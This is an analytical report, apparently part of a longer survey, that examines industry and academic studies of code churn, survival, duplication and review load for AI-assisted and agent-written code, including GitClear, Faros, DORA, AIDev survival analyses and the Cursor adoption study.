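Churn has increased least dramatically. The two samples disagree about 2022 by 0.7 points, which is more than a third of the later rise. Harding and Kloster had also projected churn of 7.1% for 2024, by asking a GPT-4 model to fit a curve to four yearly values. The slides show 5.1% a year after that, so the predicted doubling since 2021 doesn't seem to have happened. (The slides also claim 29 million developer-years of data, which would mean four changed lines per developer per year and is presumably a slip.)

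### Developers compared by AI use

For the January 2026 report, Harding had usage records from the makers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, so GitClear could measure how much AI each developer used each week. The sample is 2,172 developer-weeks from commercial teams between September and December 2025. Harding sorts these weeks into groups, from no AI use to "power" use, which is meant to capture the top 5% of users.

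| Per week | No AI use | Regular use | Power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Churned lines per 100 Diff Delta | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Minutes that colleagues spend on review | 133 | 416 | 482 |

Diff Delta is GitClear's own score for substantial, lasting changes to code. The fourth row follows from the two above it. Regular users also copied 4.1 times as many lines as non-users, roughly in proportion to their output. Harding gives no corresponding figure for moved code.

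#### Churn in proportion to output

GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* summarizes this study as finding 4 to 10 times as much durable code and 9 times as much churn. On those figures, churn per unit of durable code could have more than doubled (9 / 4 = 2.25) or fallen slightly (9 / 10 = 0.9).

The range is wide because the summary combines two groups. The ninefold churn is for regular users, who had 4.2 times the output of non-users. Power users had about 14 times the output and 19 times the churn. Per unit of Diff Delta, churn was therefore 2.3 times as high for regular users as for non-users, and 1.4 times as high for power users. If AI use directly caused churn, we would expect the heaviest users to have the highest rate. But Harding warns that the power-user group is too small for firm conclusions, so its lower rate may be due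 to chance.

Even the figure of 2.3 treats Diff Delta as an amount of code, when it is a weighted score. GitClear gives up to 10 points for an added line, 20 for an updated one and 25 for a deleted one. Copied and moved lines get no points, and new lines added in bulk get fewer than the full score. If regular users add more of their code in bulk, each of their points represents more lines. If each represented 2.3 times as many lines as a non-user's point, regular users' churn per line would be no higher than non-users'. GitClear must have the line data that could settle this, since it computes the score from them.

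More frequent commits could also explain part of the increase. Only code that reaches the repository can churn, and regular AI users commit five times as often as non-users. The same two rewrites of a function count as churn if the developer pushes each version, but not if they push only the final one. Frequent commits are usually considered good practice, and many AI tools make them easy.

#### What else differs between the groups

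Harding gives three reasons why heavy AI users would be more productive even without AI. Senior engineers tend to adopt the tools early. Start-ups do too, and by GitClear's figures the median start-up developer produces 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large company. Developers also turn to AI in their most productive weeks, when they are prototyping or free of meetings.

These explanations apply to churn as well as to output. Harding says that senior engineers prototype aggressively and push code with less review, and that start-ups ship first and write tests later. These habits would lead to more rewriting of recent code even if nobody used AI. Dividing churn by output corrects for how much people produce but not for these habits.

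Comparing developers with themselves is fairer. Regular users produced about 25% more than in the same week a year earlier, whereas the gap between groups was fourfold. Even 25% may be too high, because a week of heavy AI use is often a busy week, while the same week a year earlier could have been an ordinary one. Harding makes this comparison for output but relies on the gap between groups for churn. The ninefold difference in churn would probably also shrink a lot if developers were compared with themselves.

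### The study of 623 million changes

GitClear's next study, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication is 81% higher than before AI and moved code is 70% lower. Harding said churn rose "only somewhat", and he was encouraged that duplication had not grown faster.

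GitClear now defines duplication as at least five consecutive repeated lines, so the 81% figure doesn't continue the earlier series on copied lines. Among its new measures, changes to code untouched for over a year fell by 74% from 2023. New commits contain 35% fewer calls to other functions. Code that suppresses errors instead of handling them became 47% more common, which may matter most to later maintainers because suppressed errors make faults harder to locate.

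A quarter of the commits were AI-assisted, though LeadDev doesn't explain how the study identified them. The reported changes compare earlier commits with later ones, whether or not AI helped to write them. To check how much AI-assisted commits could have contributed, suppose they also made up a quarter of the latest year's commits and that all commits were equally large. Even if AI-assisted commits moved no code, the other commits would have had to move 60% less than before to produce a total fall of 70%. For AI-assisted commits to explain the whole fall, they would have to be seven times as large as the rest.

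Either the study missed a lot of AI use, or developers now move less code even when they work without AI. The second would not be surprising. Harding attributes the decline in moved code to people building new things and no longer maintaining old ones, and a team can adopt that habit for reasons largely unrelated to whether AI wrote a particular commit.

### Faros and the ratio of deleted to added lines

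Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports a much more alarming figure, an 861% increase in churn. Faros sells a platform that collects data from companies' engineering tools, and the report draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It measures AI use from records of how many developers use an AI tool each week, and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

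Comparing each team with itself controls for lasting differences between companies, unlike Harding's comparison of groups, but not for other things that changed over the two years. Faros also published only statistically significant results that covered at least six companies, so measures on which AI use made no difference would not appear.

Faros defines churn differently, as the number of lines deleted in a quarter divided by the number added, counting only merged code. Deleted lines count regardless of their age. The company acknowledges that it can't tell from its data whether the increase comes from rework on AI-written code, the replacement of old systems, or developers returning sooner to code they were never happy with. GitClear found a 74% fall in changes to old code, which makes the replacement of old systems a less likely explanation, at least if the two companies have similar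 customers.

The size of the increase is also hard to reconcile with GitClear's data. In GitClear's slides, developers deleted 0.49 lines for every line they added in 2022, and the ratio was the same in 2025. An 861% increase would multiply that ratio by 9.6, to almost five deleted lines for each added one, and no product could shrink at that rate for long. Either most of Faros's teams must have started from a far lower ratio, or a few teams that had deleted almost nothing dominate the average.

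The figures on production failures have a similar problem. Incidents per pull request rose by 243%, while monthly incidents rose by 58% and each developer merged 16% more pull requests. If the number of developers stayed constant, the last two figures imply that incidents per pull request rose by only 36%. A plausible reason for the mismatch is that Faros averages percentage changes over teams, and different teams supply different measures.

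A 36% increase in incidents per pull request would still be unwelcome, but the average pull request also grew by 51%. Incidents per changed line would then have fallen by about 10%. Bugs rose by 29% per pull request, so bugs per changed line would have fallen by about 15%. These are rough calculations from averages that may not describe the same teams. Faros plans to examine whether the increase remains after adjusting for pull request size, which seems essential before concluding that the code itself got worse. The total number of incidents, which is what users experience, still rose.

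### DORA's surveys

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveys people who work in the field. According to LeadDev, DORA's 2024 survey associated 25% more AI use with 7.2% more instability (roughly, how often a release causes a failure that needs fixing). Harding cites DORA for a rise of about 15% in defects for the same increase in AI use, so second-hand reports of these results need some care.

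The association with instability persisted in DORA's 2025 survey. GitClear lists an estimated effect of 0.1 on instability, while the largest effect, 0.17, was on how effective individuals felt. If these effects are standardised, as is usual in such research, the link with instability is small. LeadDev reports that DORA's 2026 analysis of the return on AI investment also pointed to instability.

DORA and Faros disagree about which teams AI harms. According to Faros AI's description of the 2025 findings, DORA believes AI amplifies existing strengths and weaknesses, so good engineering practices offer some protection. Faros found that mature organisations deteriorated as much as the others. It attributes the difference to DORA's use of surveys, which it says record how developers feel before the consequences arrive. But DORA's respondents did report more instability, which is the kind of downside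 Faros thinks surveys miss. Faros also has a commercial interest in this criticism, because surveys are the main alternative to the product it sells.

Harding and Kloster predicted in early 2024 that rising churn would show up in DORA's failure rates. Failure rates did rise, but nobody has shown that the teams with more churn had more failures. Two years later, Harding still listed the relation between churn and defects as a topic for future research, along with whether AI-assisted code takes longer to change afterwards. Evolution environments try to answer the second question.

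### What a rewritten line can mean

GitClear and Faros both sell software that measures the problems they describe, so their counts are more useful than their conclusions. Harding argues that GitClear has no stake in the result, since its earlier reports pleased sceptics and its latest one pleases enthusiasts. That is partly fair, but either result gives managers a reason to buy measurement software. This commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and Faros in particular is open about what its churn figure can't show.

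GitClear's interpretation of churn has also changed, though its definition barely has. In 2024, Harding and Kloster treated churn as code that was "either incomplete or erroneous" when its author pushed it. By 2026, Harding suggested that senior developers use AI to produce a rough version and polish it through heavy churn before review. The company's documentation says churn results from reimplementing a prototype more cleanly as often as from unclear requirements.

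A study of how long lines of code last, *Software evolution*, lists misunderstood requirements, faults and changes that cascade from other work among the reasons why a line may change. In the shop, three rewrites on day 9 could look like this:

- A developer corrects the Norwegian rate from 15% to 25%, which is a repair.
- A developer replaces the three pasted copies with one function, which is refactoring and makes the next country easier to add.
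- The owner sees the new checkout page and wants the tax on a separate line, which is ordinary iteration.

All three count as churn, but only the first involves a mistake. Suppose nobody cleans up patch A, and another developer adds Switzerland by pasting a new branch into each file. The old lines stay as they are, so there is no churn, although the program has become harder to maintain. Churn can therefore stay low while technical debt grows, and reducing that debt can raise churn.

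The window is also too short to catch most delayed maintainability problems. If Switzerland comes up five months later, the trouble with patch A falls outside the window. A longer window would catch more of these problems but also more ordinary maintenance. *When Post-Anchor Metrics Fail* (2026) makes this criticism of studies that look for debt by counting the changes after a given commit. Ninety-seven cases that such counts had flagged as possible debt turned out to have other explanations, including classification errors and background maintenance.

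### The nearest measures in the environments

None of the environments in the earlier sections has churn in GitClear's sense among its main measures. It would not transfer directly, because two weeks mean nothing in a run that takes hours. Some of their other measures come closer to what the companies count:

| Industry measure | Nearest measure in an environment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
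| Churn | Broken tests that an agent later repairs in SWE-CI | Leaves out rewriting that no test detects |
| Duplicated lines | Duplication within verbosity in SlopCodeBench | Covers the whole program, not only the changes |
| Calls to existing functions | Reuse rate in RepoReuse | Checks specific functions that would have been useful |
| Incidents | Failures of earlier steps' tests | No users, so every failed test counts equally |

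Benchmark and industry data match most closely on duplication, which nearly doubled over the average SlopCodeBench run and rose by 81% in GitClear's latest study. Only the direction is comparable, because the first figure covers a few steps by one agent and the second covers several years of work by whole companies. Still, the match suggests that the duplication in SlopCodeBench isn't just a product of its unusual tasks.

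Researchers could define churn in steps instead of days, as the share of lines an agent adds in one step and then deletes or rewrites in the next. They would only need the code from the end of each step. The result would be hard to interpret without a comparison, because some requests, such as the move to Lua 5.3 in Multi-step SWE, force a rewrite no matter how good the design is. Running the same step on the developers' code, as SWE-Maintain does, would show how much rewriting the request itself requires.

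Low churn does not necessarily mean the code is good either. Somebody has to notice a problem before rewriting the code to fix it, and agents in FeatureArc seldom noticed their earlier errors. Such an agent would leave its broken code alone, so its churn would be low. In the companies' data, people are usually there to notice problems. Faros found that agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own, so most of the churn in its data comes from developers working with AI.

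## How long agent-written code survives in open-source projects

Churn covers only the first few weeks after a line is written. Survival analysis follows the line for months and records when, if ever, somebody changes it. Medical researchers use this method because some patients are still alive when a study ends. It suits code because many lines are likewise unchanged when researchers stop tracking them.

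### Survival curves and hazard ratios

The researchers track each line of code from when a maintainer merges its pull request until a later commit changes or deletes it. A line that is still unchanged when observation ends is censored, meaning the researchers know only that it lasted at least that long.

The survival curve gives the estimated share of lines that are still unchanged after a given number of days. Suppose a study follows ten lines of the shop's code. Somebody changes two of them on their tenth day. Three others entered the study late, so observation ends when they are 30 days old. On day 50, somebody deletes one of the remaining five. The usual estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, multiplies the shares of lines that got through each of these days:

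```
S(50) = (1 - 2/10) × (1 - 1/5) = 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64
```

The three censored lines count in the first factor but not in the second. Treating them as permanent survivors would give 0.70, and leaving them out altogether would give 0.57.

The hazard is the chance that a so far unchanged line will change on a given day. The hazard ratio is the hazard for agents' lines divided by the hazard for human lines, so a ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer. If 2 in 1,000 unchanged human lines change each day, 74% are still unchanged after 150 days. With a hazard ratio of 0.8, 1.6 in 1,000 unchanged agent lines change each day, and 79% are still unchanged after 150 days.

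### The disposable code hypothesis

GitClear's reports of rising churn suggested that agents write disposable code, which projects merge quickly and soon rewrite or delete. Rahman and Shihab (2026) tested this in *Will It Survive?* on AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. Pull requests in AIDev are attributed to agents by traces such as a bot account, a branch name or a co-author credit.

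Rahman and Shihab studied 201 established projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans. They followed 210,184 lines from the merge until the end of December 2025, which was at least five months for every line. By then, somebody had changed 53.9% of the agents' lines and 69.3% of the human ones. After adjusting for the size of the pull request and the project's popularity, the hazard ratio for agents' lines relative to human ones was 0.84, contrary to the hypothesis that agents' lines would be changed sooner.

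| Author | Lines changed | Bug fixes among those changes | Lines changed by a bug fix, out of all lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 38.7% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Claude Code | 41.0% | 44.4% | 18.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 48.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 48.6% | 33.1% | 16.1% |
| Devin | 71.7% | 24.2% | 17.4% |
| All agents | 53.9% | 26.3% | 14.2% |
| Humans | 69.3% | 23.0% | 15.9% |

Devin was the only agent whose lines changed more often than human-written lines. Its users hand it whole tasks, whereas developers direct and check the other four agents to varying degrees.

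The reasons for changing agents' code and human code differed only a little. Bug fixes made up a slightly larger share of the changes to agents' code, and updates to dependencies or configuration made up a smaller share (7.7% against 12.8%). But because people changed fewer of the agents' lines, bug fixes touched a slightly smaller share of agents' code than of human code (last column, derived from the other two). The reasons are rough guesses, because software inferred them from words such as "fix" in the commit message. Rahman and Shihab cite an accuracy of about 60% for this method.

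### Studies that reached other verdicts

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They found that agents' code changed at a similar overall rate to human code but had a 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance. Projects varied widely, and each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines last longer than those of every agent, while Kraishan found that some agents' code had less churn than human code and other agents' code had about the same.

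These studies differ in both their data and their measurements. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) kept the data fixed and varied the measurement. It revisits an earlier study, *Will It Survive?*, in a revised version that covers 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects. In that version, the overall hazard ratio was 0.83 and Devin's code no longer differed reliably from human code.

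Rahman and colleagues compare human-written code with code from two groups of agents. The first group, which they call human-supervised, is Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and the second is Devin alone. Their basic analysis counts each line once and tracks it even when it moves. The table shows the hazard ratio after changing one or two analysis choices at a time.

| What changes in the analysis | Human-supervised agents | Devin |
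|---|---|---|
| Nothing (basic analysis) | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each pull request counts once | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Each block of consecutive lines counts once | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| Copied-in and generated files stay in | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Only a sample of files and lines from each pull request | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| The same sample, followed by line number | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Only changes to the code's structure count | 0.92 | 0.85 |
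| Comparison only within the same project | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Only pull requests with at least eight months of data | Too few | 1.70 |

Most of these estimates have wide margins of error. Three of the ratios for human-supervised agents (0.72, 0.67 and 0.77) differ reliably from 1, as does Devin's 1.56, while Devin's 1.70 is borderline.

#### Following a line

Inserting a line at the top of a file moves everything below it down, so software that tracks lines by number may find a different line at the old number and wrongly record a change. In the sample, tracking by number gave a modification rate of 64.5% for human code, compared with 29.0% when the software followed the line itself. Rahman and colleagues checked 300 lines by hand and found that only 36% of the changes recorded by number were real, compared with 99% of those recorded by following the line.

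The January version of *Will It Survive?* also tracked lines by line number. It reported changes to 69% of human lines, 72% of Devin's and, by its published counts, 47% of the other agents' lines. These rates are similar to the inflated 65%, 64% and 47% that line-number tracking gives in the later paper. The first version therefore probably overstated how often developers change anyone's code, but its finding about the human-supervised agents mostly holds after the correction.

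Generated files cause a similar error. A project may rebuild such a file with every release, which replaces all its lines at once. Human pull requests contained 96% of the lines in generated files, most of them in a single file, and including them makes human code look far less durable than it is.

#### Counting lines, blocks or pull requests

Devin's result depends heavily on one pull request to pdfme, a library for generating PDF files. The pull request added 36,537 lines, 42% of all Devin's lines in the data, and developers later changed only 4.8% of them. Without it, Devin's hazard ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42. The eight-month requirement has a large effect because it happens to exclude this pull request.

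All three ways of counting are valid. Counting lines shows how much of the added text lasts, while counting pull requests shows how a typical contribution fares. A reader who sees only "Devin's code lasts longer" can't tell which the researchers measured.

#### Choosing the comparison group

Code from human-supervised agents appears in 150 of the 215 projects, but Devin's appears in only 31. If those 31 projects rewrite their code unusually often or unusually rarely, comparing Devin's code with human code from all the projects partly measures differences between projects. Comparing it only with human code from the same project avoids this problem, but leaves so little data on Devin that a difference would show up reliably only if its code changed at more than three times or less than a third of the human rate.

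Even in this comparison, agents and humans don't do the same work, since a maintainer may give Copilot routine jobs and keep the difficult ones. SWE-Maintain instead gives the same agent the same task and varies only the starting code.

#### Treating lines as independent

The assumption that lines change independently has the largest effect on Devin's result. In the project lingo.dev, a single commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. A simple analysis counts these as 128 separate pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last, although they reflect a single decision by the project. Treating all lines as independent gives an interval of 0.88 to 0.91 around Devin's basic estimate. Accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together widens the interval to between 0.43 and 1.89.

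Rahman and colleagues ran 22 analyses of Devin's code across all projects, using different combinations of analytical choices. When they treated lines as independent, 15 analyses showed that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines being grouped by project, only three did, about as many as when they shuffled the authorship labels.

#### Deciding who wrote the code

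AIDev's labels are wrong for some pull requests in both the agent and human groups. In an audit of 325 pull requests attributed to agents, humans had made the substantive changes in 6.2%. Among 200 pull requests in the human group, an estimated 5.5% showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description, and 21% came from bots such as dependency updaters.

These errors don't seem to matter much. The bots contributed very few lines, and correcting for a plausible amount of hidden AI code leaves both groups' hazard ratios below 1. However, the correction relies on visible traces, and these data don't show when a developer copied code from a chatbot and submitted it under their own name.

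### Why the code changed, and who changed it

The choice of classifier can change a study's findings about why developers modify agents' code. The lingo.dev commit only restyled code, but its message began with "fix", so keyword rules counted it as a bug fix. In the revised version of *Will It Survive?*, the keyword "auth", meant to find security work, also matched part of the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, which inflated the share of preventive maintenance.

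Rahman and colleagues therefore had three language models classify 5,303 commits and compared a sample of the models' labels with human labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the keyword rules scored 0.38 and the models about 0.7, which is roughly the level of agreement between two humans who labelled the same commits. After correcting for the models' errors, they found that about 24% of the commits that changed the code were bug fixes, whether the code came from human-supervised agents, Devin or people.

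This doesn't settle the disagreement with Xia and Miller. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with keyword rules and 1.37 with language models. Neither differed reliably from 1. Xia and Miller used better rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and their labels agreed with a human's at 0.94 on 100 commits. Their finding may well be right for their projects, which they also followed for longer.

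Humans made 88% of the commits that changed agents' code. When an agent made the change, it was nearly always the one that had written the code. Devin typically returned to its own code within three days and Copilot after about six weeks. In 14 of 20 sampled returns, Devin was continuing the original work or moving on to the next item in a series, so a quick rewrite by the same agent often isn't a repair.

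### Findings that hold under nearly all the choices

Altogether, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 analyses, half of them for each group:

| Verdict, allowing for grouping by project | Human-supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts longer than human code | 24 | 1 |
| No reliable difference | 19 | 40 |
| Changes sooner than human code | 1 | 3 |

The evidence is fairly strong that code from human-supervised agents survives longer than human-written code. The estimated hazard ratio is below 1 in 42 of the 44 analyses, and shuffling the labels rarely produces as many reliable differences. Much of this result comes from Copilot, which has a hazard ratio of 0.65 (interval 0.46 to 0.95) in comparisons within projects. No other agent differs reliably from humans in those comparisons. Claude Code's interval runs from 0.14 to 1.95 because the data include only 31 of its pull requests.

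Forty analyses showed no reliable difference between how long Devin's code and human code last, but the data rule out so little that this is not evidence that Devin's code lasts as long.

The evidence therefore does not support the disposable code hypothesis for human-supervised agents, and the question remains open for Devin. However, the hypothesis is mainly about the first weeks, when the figures look less favourable to agents. Thirty days after the merge, 90.4% of human lines were unchanged, compared with 88.8% for human-supervised agents and 88.2% for Devin. The curves crossed only after 45 to 60 days. The early gaps are small enough to be chance, but ranking the code by 30-day churn would give the opposite order from ranking it over five months.

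All of this code had also passed whatever review the project required, so the results reflect both the agents and the reviewers. Developers merged it before August 2025, so it predates the 2026 models in the evolution environments.

### Why long-lived code need not be good code

A line of code can last because it works and doesn't need changing, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because developers are afraid to change it. Rahman and Shihab suggest that developers avoid changing code they didn't write, and that agents' code often has no clear owner. They didn't test this, and their results fit it poorly. Devin's code should have the least clear owner, yet developers changed it the most.

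Placement in rarely edited parts of a project explains only a little of the difference. Lines in new files and test files last longer, and human-supervised agents write more of both. But when Rahman and colleagues adjusted for this, and for each file's age and recent activity, the within-project ratio for these agents rose only from 0.81 to 0.84. Commit records don't show whether anyone runs the code.

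The worse design can even have the higher survival rate. In the shop example, if a developer adds Switzerland to patch A by pasting in more branches, all 12 of its pasted lines survive. Patch B is easier to extend, but adding Switzerland means editing the line that holds the table of rates, so only two of its three lines survive.

Low churn is therefore a poor target, because a team can reach it by putting off cleanups. Rewarding a model during training for lines that survive would have the same flaw, since it would favour patch A.

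Churn can still help identify changes worth examining. Rahman and Shihab recommend tracking the reasons for changes as well as their number, and Rahman and colleagues advise comparing agents' code only with human code from the same project, measured in the same way. Even then, results from a single project may mostly reflect its own circumstances. In wandb/weave, developers changed 17% of the lines written by human-supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans, while in the small project mini-qr they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human ones.

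## AI-assisted code in the hands of later maintainers

Survival data show when somebody changed a line, but not how hard the change was. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured that difficulty by having developers extend code that others had written with or without an AI assistant. These developers worked without AI, whereas in SWE-Maintain the next maintainer is always an agent.

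### New developers extend code by strangers

The program was a Java web application for finding recipes, with about 2,500 lines of code. In the first phase, developers added time as a search criterion. Those with an AI assistant produced 39 valid solutions, and those without one produced 37. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and added cost as a criterion. Of the 151 participants in the two phases, 95% were professional developers.

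| Result of the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | -37 (-90 to +38) |
| CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (-0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% | 0 points (-1 to +1) |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | -0.10 (-0.40 to +0.10) |

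CodeHealth is a static measure from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, and it falls when a file contains known structural problems.

None of these differences is reliable. The interval for completion time runs from about half the control group's median to 22% above it, so a large slowdown is unlikely but a moderate one is still possible. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, which they estimated gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times are also rough, because about half of all participants took breaks, and for most of them the researchers had to use the participants' own estimates.

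In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter for developers with AI. They had said beforehand that they preferred working with AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this. Still, their code did not make the next developer's work measurably harder.

The changes to the code's structure are more suggestive. Among developers who inherited AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex method worse, compared with 31% in the control group. Borg and colleagues found that the AI-assisted solutions tended to put several branches into one method, and that the next developer often added another branch. The main function in SlopCodeBench's `forge` example grew in the same way. But developers who inherited AI-assisted code also removed complex methods more often (20% against 9%). The researchers also compared so many patterns that some differences are probably due to chance.

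CodeHealth also doesn't penalise large programs. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library, and got the second-highest score of the first phase. This was unusual, since the median developer with AI added fewer lines than the median developer without it (123 versus 166). But it shows that code can score well and still leave the next person with several times as much to read.

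The participants commented on cleanup decisions that test results don't measure. One restructured part of the inherited code to make it easier to understand, then admitted that the mixture of old and new styles would cause trouble for the next maintainer. Another said they would have asked the client how much to clean up, which an agent cannot do in the environments described so far.

Borg and colleagues collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025. GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT were the most common assistants, and nobody handed the whole first task to an autonomous agent. The results are therefore weak evidence about code from present-day agents, which may involve far less human thought per line. Borg and colleagues call for controlled experiments on agents. A direct follow-up study would have people maintain code that agents had written largely alone.

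### Open-source projects after they adopted Cursor

An experiment with one follow-up task can't show technical debt that builds up over months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file. Most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025.

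The study estimates Cursor's effect using difference-in-differences, which takes the change in projects that adopted Cursor and subtracts the change in similar projects that didn't. A before-and-after comparison of adopters alone would include the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. For example, if adopters go from 1,000 to 1,500 added lines a month while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect is 500 minus 200, or 300 added lines a month.

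He and colleagues compared projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 projects in the same languages and with similar recent activity. Because projects adopted Cursor at different times, later adopters also served as a comparison for earlier ones. The method works only if the adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison group. Nobody can observe that directly, but the study found no reliable difference between the groups' trends before adoption.

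The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Average effect (95% interval) | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% (+4% to +58%) | Two months |
| Commits per month | +3% (-6% to +12%) | Two months (+55%, then +15%) |
| Warnings from static analysis | +30% (+18% to +44%) | Persisted after the gain in speed had gone |
| Code complexity | +42% (+27% to +57%) | Persisted after the gain in speed had gone |
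| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (-2% to +17%) | No reliable effect |

The increase in added lines peaked at roughly three to five times the expected number, far above the average increase. The researchers estimated monthly effects for up to six months after adoption.

Part of the apparent decline in quality comes from projects having more code. The complexity measure is a total for the whole codebase, so it tends to rise as a project grows. In a second analysis that accounts for changes in codebase size, Cursor had no reliable effect on warnings and increased complexity by 9%. The 9% figure is better evidence that the code itself became more tangled, but the larger figure from the first analysis is closer to what a maintainer has to deal with.

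#### Whether complexity slowed the projects down

The second analysis also estimated how complexity in one month affects the number of lines added in the next, and found that more complex projects added fewer lines. He and colleagues write that doubling complexity reduces added lines by 64.5%, but their published coefficient (-0.718, on logarithmic scales) implies about 39%. At that rate, the 42% rise in complexity would reduce a project's added lines by about 22%.

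That loss is substantial, but too small to explain why the gain in speed disappeared. The researchers calculate that complexity would have to reach roughly four times its earlier level to cancel Cursor's effect on speed. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Projects did add more code than expected in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration files, but developers may also be more likely to edit those files in busy months.

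This is some of the only evidence from working projects that worse structure precedes slower work, whereas in SlopCodeBench structural erosion barely predicted an agent's next result. But added lines are a poor measure of progress, because a developer who replaces three copies of a tax rule with one function may add very few.

The configuration file also shows only that somebody set up Cursor, not how much the project used it. Up to 382 of the 806 projects may also have used other AI tools. The median project had three contributors, so many teams probably had little formal review. Cursor made its agent mode the default only in February 2025, and later agents may produce different results.

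### A company that doubled its pull requests

Large teams with paid reviewers might catch more of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave the researchers data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

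The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI use had raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave an average effect since adoption of 14 to 18%, and neither estimate differs reliably from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

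The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is unreliable. The older code also uses different technology, so age may not be the cause of the gap, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a gain in building new software will carry over to maintaining old software.

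#### What a revert can detect

The quality indicators looked reassuring. The merge rate for pull requests fell from 91% to 85%, but adopting AI had no measurable effect on it. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

A revert usually means that a change failed visibly and soon, and that undoing it was easier than repairing it. If the company had started shipping many such changes, its revert rate should have risen. The rate stayed flat, which is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that.

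Most other problems never lead to a revert. Developers often fix a small bug with another change, and they can't undo a fault nobody has noticed. Once later work depends on a change, undoing it may break more than it fixes. Nobody would revert patch A from the shop example, because it charges Norwegians the right tax.

The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that heavy AI use multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4 and all their pull requests by 1.8. They also found that AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the target was set. That figure describes who or what wrote the reverts, so it doesn't show that developers undid AI-written code less often.

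The researchers therefore also looked for bug fixes in the week after a merge. The same author opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-labelled pull request than after other pull requests. But the author also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests that the extra fixes came more from a busy week than from a faulty change. The check misses the cases that matter most to a later maintainer, which are fixes by other people and problems that surface after two weeks, the longest period the researchers examined.

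Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, while new features rose 2.1 times. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or fixing new ones that AI had introduced.

### Who still reads the code

The clearest downside was a heavier review load. The company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but its pool of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

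| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The first row understates the change because the later share applies to a much larger total. If the share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier size, the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before.

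Detailed review also remained slow. Among pull requests that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the rise in volume, and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped detailed review.

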